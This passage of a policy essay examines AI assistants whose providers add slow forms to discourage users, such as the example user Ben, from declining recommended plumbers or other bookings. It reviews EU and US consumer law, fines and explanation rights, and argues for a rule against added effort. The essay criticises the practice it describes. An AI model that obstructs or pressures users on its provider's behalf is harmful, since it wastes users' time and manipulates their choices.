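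Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal also prohibits conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, including through interface design. That might stop a provider from replacing a banned form with a slow page. They leave open whether the act would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes another part of the proposal, which would require companies to give users an off switch for addictive features, much like the setting Ben needs for delays.

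The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. Suppose the assistant's provider has 100,000 users like Ben and earns $4 a day from each, or $146 million a year. The forms bring in an extra $150,000 a day, which would cover the maximum fine of about $8.8 million in about two months. An order to remove the forms would protect Ben better than the fine.

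The laws already in force in the EU and the United States cover parts of the problem.

| Law | What it covers | Why the forms might escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading and aggressive practices | They are open, and may not put enough pressure on users to count as aggressive |
| EU Digital Services Act | Deceptive and manipulative design on online platforms | An assistant may not be an online platform, and the rule excludes practices that the directive already covers |
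| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A six-minute delay is probably not significant enough |
| EU AI Act | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and explanations of some high-risk decisions | Lost time may not be significant harm, and ordering groceries is not a high-risk use |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practices | The provider can say that users could avoid the forms by leaving |
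| California's privacy regulations | Unequal effort in privacy choices | They do not apply to choosing a plumber |

Some of these laws already restrict the use of effort to discourage choices. The EU directive forbids insurers to demand irrelevant documents in order to put people off making a claim. California applies the equal-effort rule to privacy choices by requiring that the more private option take no longer to choose than the less private one. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

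Under US federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Federal Trade Commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so 7.3 million hours a year might qualify. Whether users can reasonably avoid the forms would depend largely on how hard it is to leave.

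Rights to an explanation mostly cover bigger decisions, so Ben probably couldn't find out why it took him eight minutes to book a plumber. Under the EU's data protection rules, people can usually contest a fully automated decision about something like credit and ask for a human to review it. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that they are also entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. US lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit. From January 2027, California will require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing or employment, to explain those decisions on request.

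If a company breaks the EU's rules on unfair practices, consumers can seek compensation, and approved organizations can sue on behalf of many people, which suits harms too small for one person to take to court. But the EU's revised rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026 and cover software, compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for wasted time. In the US, individuals can't sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but they can under many state consumer laws.

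These laws regulate what companies do, so version D mostly falls outside them. A provider that could add forms tomorrow has not yet treated anyone unfairly. The prospect of a penalty gives its users some protection, but none of these laws requires the provider to give up that power or share it with users. The provider could also add delay a minute at a time, so that no single change seemed material.

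### Would equal effort destroy convenience?

People use assistants to save time, and a rule that made every choice equally slow would remove that benefit. In version E, the provider might not be able to speed up bookings with other plumbers. If the law required equal effort anyway, the provider would have to slow bookings with its recommended plumber to six minutes. Ten decisions would then take an hour, as they did before the assistant existed.

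This is a good objection to strict equality, but a rule against added effort would avoid it. The provider could make any choice as quick as it liked, but it could not make refusing take longer than the task required. Version E would comply. The provider in version C would have to delete its forms, and accepting would still take one tap.

We would then need to decide what a task requires. Some effort is useful, such as confirming a large payment, but the provider should ask for the same confirmation when the recommended plumber is just as expensive. It could keep a question about the boiler if the other plumber needed the answer and the assistant didn't already have it. To stop a provider from deliberately keeping bookings with its competitors slow, the law could require it to offer one-tap booking to any plumber who supplied the same information as the recommended one. Each plumber could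 decide whether connecting to the booking system was worth the effort.

The forms are a very wasteful way to raise money, even if the provider defends them as funding for a free assistant. They bring in an extra $1.50 a day from Ben, or about $548 a year, but take 73 hours of his time, worth $2,628 at $36 an hour. Anna also spends 73 hours a year on forms, and the provider gains nothing from this because she would accept the same eight recommendations a day without them. Ben would be better off paying the provider $548 a year and keeping the 73 hours.

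Not everyone has $548 to spare, and some users would rather give up time than money. The provider could offer them a free version with forms, as long as it explained the exchange and couldn't lengthen the forms afterwards. Poorer users might still end up with a slower assistant than richer ones. Advertising or a smaller commission would be fairer if either could cover the cost.

Without the forms, many users would still accept most recommendations, because tapping once is easier than choosing a plumber themselves. But the provider would learn more from their choices, because it could see from refusals like Ben's which recommendations to improve.
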